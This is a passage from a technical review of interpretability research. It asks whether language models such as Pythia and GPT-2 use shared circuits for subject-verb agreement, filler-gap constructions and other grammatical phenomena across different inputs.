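A second test shows that using the same circuit for different forms of input isn't always desirable. Sun had phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluate logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and truth values, adding parentheses never changes the result. But the model used significantly different circuits with and without parentheses, and its accuracy fell by 40% when they were added. With "not" and "and" together, parentheses can change the result, so a good model should treat the two forms differently. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy stayed much steadier. We can therefore use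 a difference between circuits to predict errors only if we know that the model should treat the inputs the same way. We know this for agreement, because the rule is the same in every sentence frame.

Even so, the prediction may not carry over to grammar. Yao and colleagues found that in pythia-1b, an adverb before the verb halved the circuit's control without weakening the model's preference for the correct form. A model can apparently use a different mechanism and still follow the rule. This isn't a direct test, because they measured control by a single circuit, not the correlation between two. Sun didn't study a syntactic task. A direct test would compute these correlations across sentence frames and check whether the frames with unusual circuits are also the ones where the model makes mistakes.

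## The case that different circuits hide one mechanism

According to the third view, a search can return quite different sets of connections that carry out the same computation. So even if two circuits for the same task share only half of their connections, the model may still be doing the task in one way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues make the most thorough case for this view. They compared circuits for common and rare words, and they use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure but can do almost the same things.

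### Common nouns and rare nouns

Agreement follows the same rule for common and rare nouns, but word frequency affects language models in many ways, so models could plausibly use different circuits for the two. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the training data for Pythia models, and sorted words into frequency bands. The most common words in each band are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest.

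They then ran ACDC, the algorithm that tries removing one connection at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each band they generated three fresh sets of inputs and extracted a circuit from each, so they could compare differences between bands with differences between repeats within a band. Four bands and a mixed condition, with three circuits each in five models, make 75 circuits.

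Most of their analysis uses a copying task. The input is five unrelated words, a sixth, ten more, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and extracted another 75 circuits for it.

Every agreement sentence has the frame "The [subject] near the [distractor]". The two nouns come from the same band, and in clean sentences they always differ in number. For example, the clean low-band sentence "The curtains near the scaffold" needs "are", and its corrupted version, "The curtain near the scaffold", needs "is". The main comparison uses the low, medium and high bands, which each have 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns and the same distribution of word lengths. The very high band has only 46 pairs, too few to match for length.

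On their own, the circuits kept 90–94% of the full model's accuracy on average. When the researchers instead gave the circuit's connections activity from the corrupted sentence and left everything else unchanged, accuracy fell below 1%. Guessing between "is" and "are" would give 50%, so the models almost always chose the verb that fits the corrupted sentence, rather than just losing track of the subject's number.

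| Model | Connections in the average circuit | Overlap, different bands | Overlap, repeats on one band | Transfer efficiency | Own-band advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 99 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 133 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-1b | 151 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 386 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

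In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands have an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for repeats on the same band, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of a real difference between common and rare nouns. Even running ACDC twice on identical sentences gave different circuits for that model, one with 405 connections and one with 429. In Pythia-410m, circuits from different bands overlapped more than repeats on the same band did.

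### Whether the differences do anything

Suppose some connections appear only in the circuit for rare nouns. If they are there because rare nouns need special treatment, they should help with rare nouns and do little for common ones.

Transfer efficiency measures this. Let $K$ be the core, meaning the connections that appear in the circuits of all bands, and let $S_b$ be the connections that appear only in the circuit for band $b$. The boost that $S_b$ gives on the test inputs $D_{b'}$ of band $b'$ is

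$$\Delta_{b \to b'} = \mathrm{Acc}(K \cup S_b,\, D_{b'}) - \mathrm{Acc}(K,\, D_{b'})$$

Transfer efficiency is the average boost on the other bands divided by the boost on the band itself:

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{b' \neq b}\, \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the connections help all bands equally, and 0 means they help only their own. On the copying task in Pythia-1.4b, the core alone gets about 12% of the sequences right. Adding a band's own connections raises accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others, so transfer efficiency is 73.3 / 75.6 = 0.97. Adding the same number of random connections raises accuracy by only 1 point.

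On agreement, transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 in all five models. The connections that looked specific to rare nouns were almost as useful for common ones.

Two results make the measure harder to interpret. On the copying task, the boosts match the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit in every model. But Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that connections found in only one band add almost nothing once the connections that most bands share are in place. Both results can be true if either group of connections can substitute for the other. But if the test added everything outside the core, transfer would be high partly because other bands' circuits contain some of those connections too.

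A simpler comparison avoids this problem. They measured each complete circuit's accuracy on its own band and on the other two. The difference, listed in the table as the own-band advantage, never exceeds 1.9 percentage points, or about four sentences in a test set of 225. This is better evidence that the agreement circuits work across these bands.

The advantage was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410m. When the researchers reassigned the band labels in all 216 possible ways, no other assignment produced an advantage as large as the real one. The advantage shrank from 1.9 points to 0.2 when they replaced the remaining activity with zeros instead of activity from corrupted sentences, and it was close to zero when they used averages. This is only weak evidence that the corruption method created the advantage, because the circuits also worked much worse under these alternatives and a direct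 comparison found no reliable difference between the methods. So there may be a small frequency effect in this model. If so, overlap would have been a poor guide to it, since this is the model whose circuits overlapped more between bands than within them.

A looser version of the core, containing every connection that appears in at least three of the five conditions, reached on average 99.6% to 103.8% of the accuracy of a band's own circuit, depending on the model. This is partly unsurprising, because the looser core is nearly as large as a whole circuit. The largest has 367 connections. But a single set of connections works for every band, which supports the third view. The strict core, with only the connections found in all five conditions, did much worse.

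One pattern in the copying results could be mistaken for specialization. Rare words produced larger circuits, with 2,567 connections against 2,024 for the most common words in Pythia-1.4b. In the same model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of common-word sequences right, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% of rare-word sequences right. The rarer bands' own circuits scored 80% and 86%, so using common-word circuits on rare words did reduce accuracy, though the averages behind transfer efficiency hide this. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size, since a larger circuit tends to contain the connections of a smaller one. The agreement results give some support to this explanation, because rare nouns didn't consistently produce larger circuits there, and transfer was instead better from common to rare in four of the five models.

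### Why a search can find so many circuits

When two connections carry the same information, tiny differences can decide which one ACDC keeps. Suppose removing connection A changes the output by slightly less than ACDC's threshold with common nouns and slightly more with rare ones. ACDC then drops A for common nouns and keeps it for rare ones. Every later decision starts from a different remaining circuit, so the two final circuits can differ greatly even though the model processes both kinds of noun the same way.

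If this is what happens, the connections that differ between bands should be marginal. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this on the copying task using EAP-IG, which ranks connections independently by gradient-based scores. For each ACDC circuit, they selected the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG connections and checked which of the circuit's connections were among them. Depending on the model, 59–84% of the connections found in only one band were not, compared with 20–32% of those found in every band. The connections found in only one band were also unstable, with about 1% appearing in all three repeats, compared with 57–82% of the connections in the core.

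This leaves open how much of the redundancy is in the model. The search may be noisy, several equally small circuits may each be enough, or the model may contain fully separate routes for the same job. The results support the first two explanations, but to show separate routes, researchers would have to disable several circuits in the same model, one at a time and together.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check the possible circuits one by one. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that solved the task perfectly. They tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, and on average 535.8 assignments were consistent with the neurons' activity.

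As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn a vast range of tasks, so they may have fewer spare circuits than these toy networks suggest. But Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

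Their result supports only half of the third view, that different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Many of the explanations they found for a single network describe different algorithms, and all of them pass the standard tests. So finding more than one circuit isn't evidence of a single underlying mechanism, and showing that there is one requires tests of what the circuits do.

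Redundancy of this kind also occurs beyond toy networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested for it in language models from three families, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that take two steps of factual recall. One question is who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz replaced the activity of twelve selected neurons with their activity on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", which made the models prefer "Simba".

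Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The full set of twelve changed the answer for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

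These subsets may contribute to one mechanism rather than being alternative routes. The effects of individual neurons mostly added up, and when a model is unsure, a small total effect is enough to change its answer, so two groups of neurons within the same mechanism may each be able to change it. The study does show that saying twelve particular neurons change the answer is a much weaker claim than saying the model needs them.

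### Connections or whole components

How much of a shared mechanism researchers can see depends on which connections they keep clean when they test a circuit. A search may select only a few of an attention head's outgoing connections. In an edge-level evaluation, only the selected connections carry clean activity. In a component-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, all of a component's outgoing connections carry clean activity if the search selected at least one.

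They compared the connection-level and component-level tests on the copying task, using the strict core. With only the selected connections clean, the core's accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the five models. With all outgoing connections of the same components clean, it ranged from 51% to 99%. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, Pythia-1.4b. In that model, a set of connections that fails on most sequences looks almost perfect on the component-level test, because the test restores many connections that the search had removed.

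Component-level evaluation can therefore exaggerate how complete a circuit is, and probably how well it transfers, because the restored connections may include those required for the other input. It also hides that several sets of connections can do the same job.

The component level is still suitable for claims about which heads and neurons matter, but not for claims about how they are connected. Yao and colleagues replaced the whole output of each head and neuron in their pythia-1b circuit, so their results are better evidence that different constructions use the same components than that those components are connected in the same way.

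### A control with two real routes

The argument so far relies on circuits from different bands doing about equally well on each other's inputs, but a test too crude to detect separate mechanisms would give the same result. Ruling this out requires a positive control, a case where the mechanisms are known to differ and the test should detect the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers from scratch, each with four layers of four heads. Every input contains six random tokens and ends by repeating one of them. A cue at the start determines what the model should do with the repeated token. Under the first cue, it should give the token that followed the earlier occurrence, as in the copying task. Under the second, it should ignore the other tokens and give the repeated token's answer from a fixed table it memorized in training. Two inputs that differ only in the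 cue can therefore need different answers.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules depended on different parts of the model. In one model, disabling the attention heads in the upper three layers reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% and left the memorized answers intact. Disabling the MLP blocks in those layers reduced accuracy on the memorized answers from 100% to 20%, while copying stayed at 99%. Six models passed this check.

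The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests. Circuits from repeated searches for one rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's inputs. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and transfer efficiency between them was −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. On agreement, the lowest value for any model was 0.94.

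So the method can detect separate mechanisms, which makes the negative result informative. But the control is an easy case, because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms for agreement in a language model would probably have much more in common. The researchers excluded the seventh model because its memorized rule also used attention. That was reasonable for a control, but it means they never tested the method on two mechanisms that share some components.

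They also tested whether circuits transfer between agreement and copying. In the three models where the contrast was clearest, copying circuits scored at most 2% on agreement sentences, and agreement circuits scored zero on copying in all five models. Therefore, not just any circuit in these models would show high transfer between noun bands.

### Circuits that fail on different examples

Circuits with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) uses this to challenge the idea that different circuits share a mechanism. Mahale varied the settings used to search for circuits in GPT-2 small on the task with John, Mary and the drink, and 7,561 combinations of published settings each produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common summary placed the behaviour in the early layers,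 and the second most common in the late layers.

If these circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement arises by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

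Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015.

Part of the explanation is that many of these circuits were poor. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, so they had hardly any mechanism to share. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were about 95% accurate.

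Bayat Makou and colleagues report something similar for copying. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was near zero for circuits from repeated runs on the same frequency band and only 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. This still counts against specialization by frequency, which would make circuits from the same band agree more than circuits from different bands, when in fact they agreed slightly less. However, the low kappa values weaken the stronger claim that the circuits are interchangeable. The circuits may share the mechanism that handles most inputs but be incomplete in different ways. If so, either circuit would predict the model's average performance fairly well but would be poor at predicting which sentences the model gets wrong.

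### Other ways the inputs could differ

These tests could have missed several kinds of specialization. The circuits don't distinguish positions in the sentence, so if a connection matters at the subject for common nouns and at the preposition for rare ones, both circuits contain it and transfer looks perfect. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues scored positions separately and found slightly larger differences between bands than between repeats.

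They also didn't look at features inside components. A transfer test moves only a list of connections, so the same connection could carry different signals in two bands without lowering the score. Franco and colleagues found this kind of difference in GPT-2, where one head received different signals depending on the order of the names.

Swapping the activity itself would address this. On the copying task, the researchers moved the residual stream at the last position from one sequence to another. In the four larger models, at least 94% of these swaps made the model produce the other sequence's answer, whether or not the two sequences came from the same band. But these results are from the layer where the swap worked best. In Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m that was the last layer, where the stream may represent little more than the chosen word. The swaps show that the answer has the same format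 for common and rare words, but they don't show that the model found it in the same way, and the models settled on their answer in later layers when the words were rare. The researchers didn't run these swaps on agreement.

The range of inputs was narrow too. All the nouns were single tokens, and the verbs were always "is" and "are". The researchers also dropped the fifth of the sentences to which Pythia-1b assigned the lowest probability. So the result doesn't extend to invented words or to words that the tokenizer splits.

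The main limitation is that the agreement sentences all had the same frame. We can't infer from the result whether the same circuit works when a relative clause replaces the prepositional phrase, when an adverb comes before the verb, or when the sentence is in another language, script or notation. Unlike a change in word frequency, these changes can move the relevant information to other positions or require other steps. The result is therefore compatible with the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found, which came from changes in wording and word order. If circuits for English and Spanish agreement turn out to differ, an experiment with common and rare English nouns isn't enough to dismiss the difference as only apparent. That would require transfer tests between the two languages.

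## Whether different grammatical constructions share machinery

Changing the construction tests a circuit harder than changing the nouns, because the words that signal the grammatical relation change too. The filler that signals a gap after "liked" is "who" in the embedded question "I know who the man liked", but "the boy" in the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked". If a language model handles both filler-gap dependencies the same way, a mechanism found in questions should also work in clefts.

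### Teaching a network one construction

In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra training examples of one construction improve a network's performance on others, as they should if the network represents the filler-gap dependency once and uses it everywhere. They took an LSTM that other researchers had trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and retrained it with 864 added sentences. Half were clefts with a gap, like "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", and half were similar sentences without one, like "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today".

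The original network already predicted gaps in the right places in embedded questions, clefts and "tough" sentences ("These snacks are tough to buy here"), but not in topicalization ("These snacks, Mary bought today"). Extra training on clefts didn't change that. The researchers also tested islands, which are structures that can't contain a gap whose filler is outside them. For example, "It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried" is ungrammatical because the gap after "carried" is inside a relative clause. After the extra training, the network handled islands better in clefts and questions but worse in "tough" sentences. Howitt and colleagues concluded that it had learned each construction separately, from surface patterns.

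Their second experiment makes the first less conclusive. They added 864 examples of topicalization itself, and the network still didn't learn it properly. It gave "the cheese" a higher probability in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week", although only the second is grammatical. Since direct examples didn't teach the network topicalization, we wouldn't expect clefts to, even if the two constructions shared a representation. *Filling in the Mechanisms* describes the results of such retraining studies as mixed. Retraining also can't show which parts a finished model uses.

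### Moving a gap from one construction to another

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) instead intervened on fully trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They studied seven constructions. Each construction has a version with a filler and a version without one, and the two versions need different continuations. The last column of the table shows how often they found each construction in 16,622 sentences from the web.

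| Construction | With filler / without | Continuation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" type | "I know who / that the man liked" | "." / "him" | 308 (both types) |
| Embedded question, "wonder" type | "I wonder who / if the man liked" | "." / "him" | 308 (both types) |
| Main-clause question | "Who did / Did the man like" | "?" / "him" | 82 |
| Relative clause | "The boy who / and the man liked" | "was" / "him" | 504 |
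| Cleft | "It was the boy / clear that the man liked" | "." / "the boy" | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | "Who / That the man liked" | "was" / "it" | 6 |
| Topicalization | "Actually, the boy the man / the man liked" | "." / "the boy" | 6 |

They first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction in the residual stream from one or more constructions. Swapping activations along this direction should make the model continue "I know that the man liked" as though it had read "who" instead of "that". They then applied the direction to another construction without further training. If it also controls whether the model expects a gap there, the model represents a pending gap in a similar form across these constructions.

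The measure is the log odds ratio that Arora and colleagues introduced:

$$\mathrm{ODDS} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b,s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b,s)}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the sentence that receives the swap, $s$ is the source, $y_b$ and $y_s$ are their correct continuations, and $p^*$ is the model's probability after the swap. A score of 2 means the swap makes the source's continuation about seven times as likely relative to the original continuation. Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction at every layer and position and reported the best layer for each position.

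In the main experiment, they trained on six constructions and tested on the seventh. They also tested sentences that differed in animacy ("who" versus "what"). The table gives the scores that their regression coefficients imply for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Test sentences | At the filler | At "the" | At the noun | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained constructions, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
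| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Trained constructions, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

The directions transfer to constructions they weren't trained on. The score hardly drops at the verb, and it keeps well over half its size at "the". The results at "the" are particularly useful because the model hasn't reached the verb yet, so the direction must carry something like "a gap is coming".

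Two controls rule out simpler explanations. The first tested agreement in sentences like "The boy that the man liked is". The second used sentences without a filler, in which an intransitive verb like "ran" should be followed by a full stop and a transitive one like "liked" by "him". Both controls showed much less transfer than the filler-gap constructions at every position. A direction that only encoded "end the sentence here" should have transferred to the second control.

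Animacy had a surprisingly large effect. Replacing "who" with "what" in a familiar construction lowers the score more than moving to a new construction does, except at "the", where the two changes lower it about equally. Syntactic theory doesn't predict this, because the structure stays the same. Part of the drop may come from the continuation, which changes from "him" to "it", but the drop also suggests that the model's representation of a gap includes some information about what fills it.

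### Which constructions give and which receive

Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time and tested them on the others. Directions from most constructions worked well on pseudo-clefts. Directions from embedded questions transferred well to other constructions, but transfer to embedded questions was weak. Overall, directions transferred better to rarer constructions and slightly better from more frequent ones.

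Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees enough examples of each frequent construction to develop a robust mechanism for it, and handles rarer constructions by reusing the mechanism of a similar frequent one. Relative clauses and topicalization don't fit this explanation. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction but a poor source, and topicalization is among the rarest but a poor recipient. The researchers explain both exceptions by their dissimilarity to the other constructions. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and with so few constructions, almost any two exceptions would differ from the rest in some way.

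Their regressions support a role for similarity. They coded whether two constructions have the same type of filler, sit inside the same type of phrase, invert the subject and auxiliary, and move the filler for emphasis. At the word "the", a match in filler type raised the score by about 2.1, and so did a match in the type of surrounding phrase. The other two features added 1.0 and 0.7. These are large effects, since the average score was about 2. But the coding can't separate abstract similarity from similar wording, because two constructions with the same type of filler often both contain the word "who".

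The dependency can also cross a clause boundary, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Directions from one-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", as expected, since the sentences are indistinguishable until then. They lost most of their effect at "said" and recovered gradually, with clear transfer at "liked". So the model doesn't seem to carry one unchanged signal from the filler to the gap. This limits generality more seriously than the difference between questions and clefts does, because filler-gap dependencies differ from local patterns in that they can span any number of clauses.

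### When the rest of the sentence blocks a gap

A construction may use the general mechanism without showing its usual effect. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, even though "what" is the object of the second verb in both. Linguists call the second kind a coordination island. When 442 people rated sentences like these, the ratings ranged widely from good to bad, depending on the words.

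In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) compared these ratings with the predictions of 25 models that had 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The more acceptable people found a sentence, the more strongly the models connected "what" to the gap, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. They then learned DAS directions from ordinary questions, such as "I saw what she got", in three small models and applied them to 33 coordinated phrases. The directions worked best for the phrases in which the model predicted a gap.

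Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the model uses its ordinary filler-gap mechanism in all these sentences and blocks it to varying degrees. The correlation alone doesn't show that the model blocks the mechanism. If the model never starts to predict a gap in "what she drank whiskey and played", the swap has no gap prediction to carry over, and the score will be low even if nothing blocks the mechanism.

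A second experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers used 12 phrases to learn a direction that makes the model process an unacceptable sentence like an acceptable one. The direction also worked on 4 held-out phrases, and phrases of intermediate acceptability lay between the extremes. So something close to a single graded quantity controls whether the model expects a gap.

This quantity may depend on vocabulary as much as on structure. A simple classifier could tell all 16 phrases apart using only averaged word vectors for the first verb phrase ("looked down" or "hates art"). Boguraev and Mahowald also applied the direction in GPT-2 to 100,000 snippets from books. Snippets at one end used "and" to link events, as in "crept up and stolen", and those at the other used it to join things, as in "meat and bread". They suggest that the model represents the two uses differently, but acknowledge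 that the direction could partly reflect whether the first verb takes an object.

When a circuit found in one kind of sentence has no effect in another, the second kind may use a separate mechanism, or it may use the same mechanism while other words in the sentence suppress it.

### Shared heads for gaps, but not for "any"

Kumon and Yanaka patched individual attention heads and MLP blocks in the same seven filler-gap constructions, because a direction in the residual stream doesn't show which components wrote the information there. In Pythia 1B, heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 (counting from zero) stood out in all seven. Early MLP blocks process the filler, the heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks use it to choose the continuation.

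The same heads were important in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. In larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models (1B and 12B), a small set of heads was also shared across constructions, though not at the same depth. In Pythia 1B, the head that carries the subject's number to the verb is in layer 13 and is not one of the three shared heads.

Kumon and Yanaka then amplified the output of the three heads while the model judged sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences rose or was already near its maximum, including for gaps in subject position, which the search hadn't covered. Accuracy on agreement also rose, but only where a distractor separates the subject from the verb. Accuracy on islands, negative polarity items and quantifiers improved noticeably too. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads may help capture hierarchical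 structure in general, not only gaps. But they didn't amplify other heads for comparison, so it's hard to say how much these three differ from the rest.

These results may be compatible with the weak transfer from relative clauses to other constructions that Boguraev and colleagues found, because the two methods test different things. Patching a head separately within relative clauses and within clefts shows that the head matters in both. Applying a direction from one construction to the other works only if the information also has the same form in both. The same heads could carry signals that differ somewhat with the type of filler or the surrounding phrase. The two studies used different Pythia models in their main analyses, so testing this would require applying both methods to the same heads.

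Frequency also seems to affect how long the model takes to learn a construction. The effects of patching the residual stream had reached roughly their final size by step 4,000 in embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 in pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer. The model eventually used the same heads for both.

The result was different for negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever". Kumon and Yanaka tested eight contexts that allow them, including "no", "if", "only", questions and superlatives, and found that the important components varied. After "no", for example, attention moved the relevant information in earlier layers than in other contexts, and for conditionals and superlatives the models relied on different heads and MLP blocks at the last position. An earlier study of a small LSTM had suggested that one mechanism covers all such contexts, but Kumon and Yanaka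 found no sign of one in the transformers they tested.

This is what we'd expect if the contexts share no single grammatical property. But the test sentences may have contributed to the contrast. All the filler-gap sentences follow nearly the same template and end in a verb with a missing object, while the sentences with "any" vary more in length and structure, from "Only the boys have" to "The host will sleep if the guest eats". Kumon and Yanaka also judged whether contexts share machinery by comparing patterns of patching scores, and did not test transfer between contexts. The result is good evidence against a mechanism as localized as the one for gaps, but weaker evidence that the contexts share nothing. Amplifying the three filler-gap heads improved accuracy on negative polarity items, so some of these contexts may rely partly on those heads.

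### How far to trust a learned direction

The strongest evidence for interchangeable information comes from DAS, which is trained to find a direction that produces the desired output. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether these directions still work on new sentences. They trained DAS on 200 sentences per construction, then tested it on new sentences with the same vocabulary and template, and on sentences with entirely different words and a second template.

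In the residual stream of Pythia 1B, the directions learned by DAS failed on unfamiliar sentences, while the patching results barely changed. When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to the outputs of single attention heads, the results were closer to those from patching, though still weaker on unfamiliar sentences. They conclude that DAS had fitted features of the training sentences instead of the dependency.

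The comparison slightly favors patching, which takes a component's whole activity from a new source sentence each time and so carries over the relevant information whatever its form. DAS reuses a direction learned from other sentences. Patching can succeed if the same components matter in both sets of sentences, but DAS also needs the information to have the same form. DAS's failure could mean that the learned direction was poor, or that the model represents a pending gap somewhat differently in sentences with other words. Training a direction on a much wider range of sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

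Transfer results from DAS can overstate or understate how much two constructions share. They can overstate it if both constructions use the same words and the direction has learned something about those words. Boguraev and colleagues' templates share most of their vocabulary, which may have raised the scores. Vocabulary alone can't explain the results, though, because their controls share much of it too and showed little transfer. Transfer results can understate sharing if the direction has fitted details of one construction, because it will then fail on another even when the underlying mechanism is the same. This could be why "who" transferred poorly to "what".

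DAS can also force arbitrary outputs, and Arora and colleagues found that in larger models its directions were sometimes less selective than those from probes. Boguraev and Mahowald controlled for this by training a second direction on the same sentences with the labels reversed and subtracting its effect. This removes the part of the score that DAS could achieve for any labels, but it doesn't show that the direction works with new words. A convincing result needs both this control and a test on new words.

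These problems are less likely to affect Yao and colleagues' swaps between constructions in pythia-1b, because the researchers moved the recorded activity of whole heads and neurons and did not use a trained direction.

### Units that respond to 67 kinds of error

Studies of one dependency can't show whether a model has machinery for grammar in general. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared all 67 phenomena in BLiMP, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used functional localization, a neuroscience method for finding the parts of a brain that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to another.

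The units here are single entries of the residual stream after each layer. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, has 28 layers with 3,072 entries each, or about 86,000 units. The researchers recorded each unit's activity at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ignoring its sign, and computed

$$t_u = \frac{\bar g_u - \bar b_u}{\sqrt{s_{g,u}^2/n + s_{b,u}^2/n}}$$

where $\bar g_u$ and $\bar b_u$ are the unit's average activity on $n$ grammatical and $n$ ungrammatical sentences, and $s_{g,u}$ and $s_{b,u}$ are the standard deviations. For each phenomenon they kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$, then measured how many of these units two phenomena had in common. Two random selections would have 1% in common.

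The sets of units for different sentences with the same phenomenon overlapped by 63–95%. The sets for different phenomena were usually quite different, based on averages for some of BLiMP's 12 categories.

| BLiMP category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 9.5% |
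| Anaphor agreement ("the girl saw herself") | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Negative polarity items | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The units for the three kinds of agreement also overlapped with each other by 15–23%, compared with 6–8% between agreement and other phenomena. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models and that the models have no units for syntax in general.

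Part of the overlap between kinds of agreement may have little to do with agreement. In a control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another that kept the sentence grammatical but changed its meaning. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, not much less than the 15.3% overlap between the units for anaphor agreement and those for the other kinds of agreement.

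Circuit discovery searches for the parts of a model that make it predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Localization searches for units that respond differently at the end of a complete sentence if the verb was wrong. A neuron that detects plural subjects is equally active in "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old", so localization would probably miss it, although such neurons are essential to the circuit in pythia-1b. The units it does find may register an error without having helped to choose the verb.

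This could also explain why filler-gap dependencies share so few units here, even though patching found the same heads in seven constructions. BLiMP includes pairs where "who" is wrong ("She knows who the man liked him") and pairs where "who" is right ("She knows who the man liked"). A unit that is more active after "who" would respond more to the ungrammatical sentence in the first kind of pair and to the grammatical sentence in the second. The method would then select the unit for only one kind of pair, even if the model uses it for both.

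Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the units played a causal role by setting them to zero. Accuracy on the relevant phenomenon fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, though the drop ranged from 0.8 in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. When they instead set the units to a single average value, accuracy fell by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units, so by this measure the selected units mattered only slightly more. In both tests, they disabled the units for one phenomenon at a time and measured accuracy on that phenomenon. To show that different kinds of agreement depend on the same units, they would have to disable only the shared units and measure accuracy on each kind.

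### Agreement outside English

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese with Gemma-3-4B and report that the pattern holds in both languages. In Russian, it holds for some kinds of agreement. The units for anaphor agreement overlap by 46% within the category, 26% with other kinds of agreement, and 17% with non-agreement phenomena. But subject-predicate agreement, the closest match to the English agreement circuits, overlaps by only 21% within its category and 16% with non-agreement phenomena. Word inflection, which the Russian benchmark doesn't classify as agreement, has one of the highest overlaps, at 44%.

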